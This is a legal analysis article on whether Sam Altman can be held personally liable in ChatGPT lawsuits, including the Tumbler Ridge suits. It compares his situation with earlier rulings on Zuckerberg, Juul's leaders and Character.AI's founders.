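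Facebook investors who bought shares in 2017 and 2018 sued Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, along with two other executives and the company. The two sides were still fighting over a motion to dismiss almost eight years later, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) shows. Investors can also sue directors personally on the company's behalf. Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled such a suit in July 2025, on the second day of a trial in Delaware.

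Plaintiffs in business disputes also often sue executives personally. Elon Musk, for example, named Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as defendants when he sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit structure.

Governments also name executives, because consumer protection laws often cover individuals who controlled a deceptive practice, and a court order against a person can still apply at his next job. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company's chief executive to set up security programs at certain companies he might run in future. Several states' settlement with the e-cigarette maker Juul also bound its former directors and executives, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Over Three Years of Litigation Helps Secure Settlement Barring Juul From Marketing*. Kentucky's attorney general has sued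 the two founders of the chatbot app Character.AI.

Governments do not always succeed when they sue executives personally. New Mexico sued Zuckerberg along with Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023, and a state judge dropped him from the case the next year. Being a government also helps British Columbia less than it might seem, because it is suing Altman for negligence, as an injured person would.

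### How often injured people name the chief

The lawsuits over children's use of social media give the best available measure of how often technology chiefs are sued personally. By November 2024 there were more than 1,000, and 25 of them named Mark Zuckerberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* (2024). That is at most 2.5 percent. Many of the other plaintiffs had used Facebook or Instagram and could have sued him too. Zuckerberg was famous for his control over Meta, so he would have been an obvious choice if lawyers routinely sued technology chiefs over injuries.

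All 38 Tumbler Ridge suits filed by September 2026 name Altman. The contrast with other technology chiefs is real but a little exaggerated, because the families and witnesses share lawyers, who could decide once to sue him and repeat the claim in each complaint.

Bloomberg Law also said it is generally difficult to hold the head of a large company personally responsible. Lawyers may name few chiefs as defendants because they expect to lose. If so, the claims they do bring should be stronger than average, and the results would overstate an ordinary plaintiff's chance of winning.

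### Why the claims against Zuckerberg failed

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal social media cases in Oakland, in the same district as the Tumbler Ridge cases. The social media plaintiffs brought 15 kinds of claim, mostly against the companies. Only two were against Zuckerberg, for fraudulently and negligently hiding the platforms' dangers from the public.

That left out the most natural accusation, that he had helped design a harmful product. The plaintiffs instead relied on his reassuring public statements. The judge considered the most concrete of these to be "we do not allow people under the age of 13 to sign up."

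Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both claims in April 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024). By then the plaintiffs had told her they were suing over what Zuckerberg left out, not over any false statement. Silence is wrongful only when a person has a duty to speak. The plaintiffs argued that Zuckerberg had this duty because he knew more than they did about the harm, had told the public part of the truth, and was a famous and trusted figure.

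She rejected all of this because none of the plaintiffs had dealt with him personally. They had used his company's products and perhaps heard him on a broadcast. Their lawyers had called him "Silicon Valley's approximation of a philosopher king." She replied that, under their theory, "any individual recognizable to the public" would have a duty to disclose.

The plaintiffs had also belatedly argued that Zuckerberg was liable because he took part in Meta's concealment. The judge let them rewrite the claim on that basis, and she sounded receptive at a hearing in July. Many chief executives are hands-off, she said, but "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them" (Atkins, 2024, *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*).

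She dismissed the new version on November 7, 2024. The plaintiffs had argued that Zuckerberg controlled the platforms' development, knew the risks, refused to spend more on child safety and misled the public, according to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*. (The article attributes these claims to 33 states that were suing Meta, but they came from the 25 injury cases.) The plaintiffs also said that in 2020 Zuckerberg stopped a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts supported the ban.

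The claim was about concealment, and letting people use a filter does not conceal anything, even though it looks like the kind of personal act a plaintiff needs. Goldman (2025) explains in *Recapping Three Social Media Addiction Opinions from Fall (Catch-Up Post)* that the plaintiffs had to allege that Zuckerberg "directed, sanctioned, or participated in Meta's concealment," and that they could not point to any occasion when he had ordered someone to suppress information. Insurance Journal reported that they had called him the "guiding spirit" behind the concealment. Gonzalez Rogers answered that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient."

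She accepted that discovery might show Zuckerberg had been more active, but dismissed the claims against him. The claims against Meta remained, so the plaintiffs could keep looking for evidence of what he did.

Altman's lawyers will probably rely heavily on these rulings, but there are good reasons to doubt that they settle much about him. Gonzalez Rogers applied the laws of 13 states, not including California. Federal rules also require more detail for fraud claims than for negligence claims, and the main claim against Altman is negligence. Goldman, a law professor, calls everything trial judges decide in the social media cases "a rehearsal for the inevitable appellate court review."

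### Why the claims against Juul's leaders went forward

Judge William Orrick, who sits in the same federal district, was more willing to keep individuals in the case against Juul. Although Juul sold e-cigarettes, its founders were in a similar position to Zuckerberg because it was a San Francisco start-up accused of getting young people addicted to its product.

In July 2021 Orrick ruled on 19 test cases from 14 states. The plaintiffs were between 15 and 27 years old, and some said they had been addicted since age 12. They accused Juul of marketing to the young, understating how much nicotine its products contained and presenting them as a safer alternative to cigarettes. The founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen, asked Orrick to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that they had not personally taken part in testing, designing, marketing or selling the product.

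Orrick disagreed, finding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that both men "engaged in acts that had the intent and impact of misleading the public," Courthouse News reported. He also kept most of the fraud and negligence claims against three board members, Nicholas Pritzker, Hoyoung Huh and Riaz Valani. The plaintiffs said these directors had used their power over the company to continue its youth marketing so that they could profit when the tobacco company Altria invested. Altria paid $12.8 billion for its stake in 2018.

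The case against the founders, Monsees and Bowen, differs fairly clearly from the one against Zuckerberg. The plaintiffs were suing over people being misled, and they accused Monsees and Bowen of misleading them. The social media plaintiffs claimed concealment but pointed to a decision by Zuckerberg about filters, which did not match that claim.

The directors are harder to distinguish from Zuckerberg. Orrick relied on their "positions on and control over the Board and management," which is close to what Gonzalez Rogers later found inadequate. The plaintiffs also alleged what the directors used that control for and how they hoped to gain, but Zuckerberg's accusers had alleged more than control too. Differences in state law cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because both rulings involved Connecticut, Georgia, New York, North Carolina and Virginia law. Part of the explanation is probably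 that Orrick read similar allegations more generously. Neither ruling binds Judge Corley, who has the Tumbler Ridge cases.

Orrick was much stricter about product liability. He dismissed the strict liability claims against the founders and directors because he concluded that the law did not extend a manufacturer's liability to the people who ran it. Mealey's (2022) reported that in January 2022 he dismissed more claims against the three directors because they fell outside state product liability laws meant for manufacturers and sellers. Bloomberg Law's *Juul Directors See Some Claims Tossed in Advance of Test Trials* (2022) reported that users from Louisiana and Mississippi also lost their fraud claims against the directors, while a Connecticut user kept theirs. Gebala's lawyers will have trouble persuading a judge who follows Orrick that Altman counts as a maker or seller of ChatGPT.

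In December 2022, Juul settled more than 5,000 cases that roughly 10,000 plaintiffs had brought against the company and its officers and directors, according to Convenience Store News. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers said in a statement carried by Business Wire that the settlement was in the best interests of all their clients after more than three years of hard litigation. Because of the settlement, no jury in those cases decided whether the founders or directors were personally to blame.

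### What the Character.AI judge did and did not decide

Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a teenager's suicide, is the closest case in subject matter. The teenager's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the model behind the app. She also alleged that they had wanted to release an earlier chatbot while working at Google, and that when Google refused on safety grounds, they formed their own company to get around its rules. They later returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

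Those allegations are far more personal than anything the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have said about Altman's work on GPT-4o. But Judge Anne Conway never decided whether the allegations made the founders liable. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), the founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they lived elsewhere. Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave the court no such power. She argued instead that the company was the founders' "alter ego," a form of piercing the corporate veil that does not depend on whether they took part in a tort.

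Conway found that allegations in the complaint "conceivably could support an alter-ego theory." She denied the founders' motion and gave Garcia time to gather evidence about jurisdiction, but allowed the founders to make the same argument again after 90 days. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project considerably overstate this ruling when they say the founders' personal involvement gave the court jurisdiction.

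Conway was more helpful to plaintiffs when she rejected the founders' and Google's objection that Garcia had lumped the defendants together. She found Garcia's complaint "not a model of clarity" but said it gave each of them fair notice because it alleged that they had all worked together on the product. Gebala's lawyers could cite this ruling to defend their references to "Altman and the company leaders," although Conway was following the rules of a different federal appeals court from the one that covers California.

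Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the January 2026 settlement covered the founders as well as the companies. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

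### The ruling in Altman's own favor

Gonzalez Rogers also dismissed the trademark claims against Altman and Brockman, although the rival company's founder, Guy Ravine, described direct dealings with Altman. Ravine said Altman asked him in 2015 to change the company's name and in 2022 asked about buying the web address open.ai, Courthouse News reported. As in the Zuckerberg case, the plaintiff had facts about the chief executive but not about his part in the wrong, because knowing about a rival's name or offering to buy it is different from directing OpenAI to infringe it. No Tumbler Ridge plaintiff is known to have had any contact with Altman before the shooting.

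### How the Tumbler Ridge claims compare

| Case and court | What the individual allegedly did | Result | Compared with the claims against Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, N.D. Cal., April and November 2024 | Controlled the platforms, knew they harmed children and hid the danger | Dismissed twice | The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs don't need to prove concealment to win on negligence |
| Juul's founders, N.D. Cal., July 2021 | Misled the public about the product | Most fraud and negligence claims survived, but strict product liability did not; settled | The GPT-4o claim also rests on the individual's own alleged acts |
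| Juul's directors, N.D. Cal., July 2021 and January 2022 | Used their control to continue youth marketing for profit | Mixed; settled | Similar to the claim that Altman approved what others decided, but with a clearer motive |
| Character.AI's founders, M.D. Fla., May 2025 | Personally designed much of the model | No ruling on personal liability; settled | Altman allegedly set the schedule and policies, not the code |
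| Altman and Brockman, N.D. Cal., trademark case | Knew of a rival's name; Altman also met its owner and later asked to buy his rights | Dismissed | Rushlow also relies on information and belief, but alleges that Altman routinely signed off on reports to the police |

The GPT-4o allegation resembles the one about Zuckerberg's filters, since each chief executive allegedly overruled people who were worried about safety so that the company could offer users a product or feature. The social media plaintiffs could not use the filter decision because they had sued Zuckerberg only for hiding dangers. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing Altman over the product's design and testing, so the GPT-4o allegation fits their claim. A judge who accepted everything Gonzalez Rogers wrote about Zuckerberg could still let that claim past a motion to dismiss if the plaintiffs had adequately alleged duty and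 causation.

The referral claim is a closer call. If Corley reads it as alleging only that Altman was in charge and must have known, it resembles the claims Gonzalez Rogers rejected. If she credits the alleged sign-off routine, it is stronger than the case against Juul's directors, because the plaintiffs would be describing a specific job Altman did and not just his position.

Gonzalez Rogers's first ruling could also hurt the plaintiffs' case. She was deciding whether Zuckerberg had a duty to disclose, which is not the duty at issue in Tumbler Ridge, but she was plainly reluctant to hold that a chief executive owes legal duties to people he has never dealt with. Altman's lawyers can make the same argument, and Altman is even further removed from the people suing him, most of whom are not suing as users of his company's product.

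### The ChatGPT lawsuits that name Altman

Others had sued Altman over ChatGPT before the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs did. Adam Raine's parents named him in August 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman followed in California state courts that November, four over suicides and three by people who said the chatbot had damaged their mental health. The estates of Suzanne Adams and of Stein-Erik Soelberg, the son who killed her, each sued him too, as did the woman known as Jane Doe. With Florida's suit of June 2026, these suits total 12, not counting those from Tumbler Ridge.

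Including the 38 from Tumbler Ridge, at least 50 lawsuits have named Altman personally. The governments of Florida and British Columbia each brought one, and individuals or estates brought the other 48. The true total is probably higher, because news reports about ChatGPT lawsuits often mention only OpenAI.

More than three-quarters of the fifty suits against Altman concern a single shooting, and Edelson PC is involved in at least 39 of the fifty (the Raine and Doe cases and the 37 brought by people from Tumbler Ridge). The number is large mostly because one firm names Altman whenever it sues his company over ChatGPT, so the suits are not fifty independent judgments that he was personally at fault. Naming him may be a sensible strategy, but the number of suits is weak evidence that suing technology chiefs has become normal and no evidence of what Altman did.

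#### What Florida says about him

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in state court in Highlands County on June 1, alleging deceptive practices and public nuisance. The state seeks to hold Altman liable for "reckless and willful conduct" (Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC, Fla. 10th Cir. Ct., complaint ¶ 7).

Many of the complaint's early allegations about Altman are general. The state alleges in paragraph 15 that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and in paragraph 28 that he "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful behavior. Its allegation in paragraph 42 that he has "personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit and put into production" is a little more specific, but it gives no example there of a feature he chose. The state explains in paragraph 8 that it pleads everything on information and belief except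 the defendants' public statements.

Florida's lawyers also quote a 2026 New Yorker article in which a board member attacks Altman's honesty. That may influence how people see him, but criticism of his character is not an allegation that he took part in a particular wrong.

Florida's stronger allegation, in paragraph 58, is that Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." The state is suing over misleading marketing, and this is marketing by Altman himself. A judge might well consider it ordinary exaggeration, but it connects him to the alleged wrong in a way that Gonzalez Rogers found missing in Zuckerberg's case. It would not help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs much, since their injuries did not result from believing an advertisement.

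#### Whether any judge has ruled on his liability

As of early December 2026, no reported decision in these 50 cases had settled whether Altman was personally liable. Judges had grouped cases together, refused to pause one and ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account blocked, but none of those steps required them to examine his conduct. Corley could be the first to examine it, unless she decides beforehand that the cases belong in Canada or that neither defendant owed the victims a duty.

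### Arguments for suing executives

In 2015, the US Justice Department made the best-known official argument for pursuing individuals. Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told government lawyers in both criminal and civil cases to focus from the start on the people responsible for corporate wrongdoing. She reasoned that this would deter others, change how companies behave and make sure the right people answered for what they did.

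Holding executives personally liable makes a lot of sense, because when a company pays damages, the cost falls mainly on its shareholders, while the executive who took the risk may already have benefited. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in 1984 that personal liability is most useful when making the company pay is not enough, for example because it has too little money. That is not obviously true of OpenAI, which is also likely to cover whatever Altman owes unless a jury finds something worse than carelessness. So the deterrent would come largely from the embarrassment, the time and the prospect of answering questions under oath.

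Jay Edelson's case for suing Altman is more about responsibility than deterrence. He blames the destruction of the town on decisions by both Altman and OpenAI. If Altman did make those decisions, it is hard to see why he should be safer from a lawsuit than any other employee who carelessly hurts someone. But this argument gives the plaintiffs no reason to sue a chief executive who was not involved.

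Tech Justice Law Project thought that keeping Character.AI's founders as defendants in the Garcia case had implications for later lawsuits. It was probably right that other lawyers would notice, but the effect on the law has been small so far because the founders settled before Judge Conway or a jury decided what they were responsible for.

### Arguments against

Companies complain that lawyers name executives to force a settlement. In 2022, Delaware changed its law so that corporations could protect senior officers from some shareholder claims. Many companies then asked their investors to approve the protection, commonly arguing that plaintiffs had been adding officers to lawsuits to stop judges from dismissing the cases. The protection does not cover claims by injured outsiders, so Altman could not use it against the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, but he has similar reasons to want a case to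 end before he has to testify.

Past cases partly support this complaint, since Juul and Character.AI both settled while individuals were still defendants. But Juul faced thousands of cases and Character.AI faced several over harm to young people, so each company had strong reasons to settle anyway. OpenAI is still fighting the Tumbler Ridge suits, so naming Altman has not yet led to a settlement there.

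Publicity is also a concern, because a famous defendant attracts more attention than a limited liability company, and Gebala's lawyers put Altman's name first. Gonzalez Rogers refused to create special duties for well-known people, which is a good reason to think fame should not make a chief executive easier to sue. But it would be just as wrong to dismiss a well-supported claim because the defendant is famous and the plaintiffs' lawyer likes talking to reporters.

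The most serious objection is that personal liability could make executives worse at their jobs. Kraakman warned that managers might become too cautious, or demand more pay and insurance, if they had to bear the cost of mistakes made for the company's benefit. Justice Mosk had a similar worry about directors in his Village Green dissent. The plaintiffs might want an AI company to be more cautious before releasing a product. But executives might also protect themselves by reporting every alarming conversation to the police, however weak the evidence, which would be less welcome.

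Executives could also protect themselves by knowing less. Under the personal participation rule, a chief who approves every difficult report to the police is easier to sue than one who leaves the decision to his staff and never asks about it. Yet most people would probably want someone senior to hear about a user who frightened a dozen employees. California law reduces this problem, but does not remove it, by letting an officer rely on reasonable advice and by making him liable for some specific dangers that he should have noticed. If the September plaintiffs are right that Altman personally signed off on these reports, his willingness to take on that job exposes him to personal liability.
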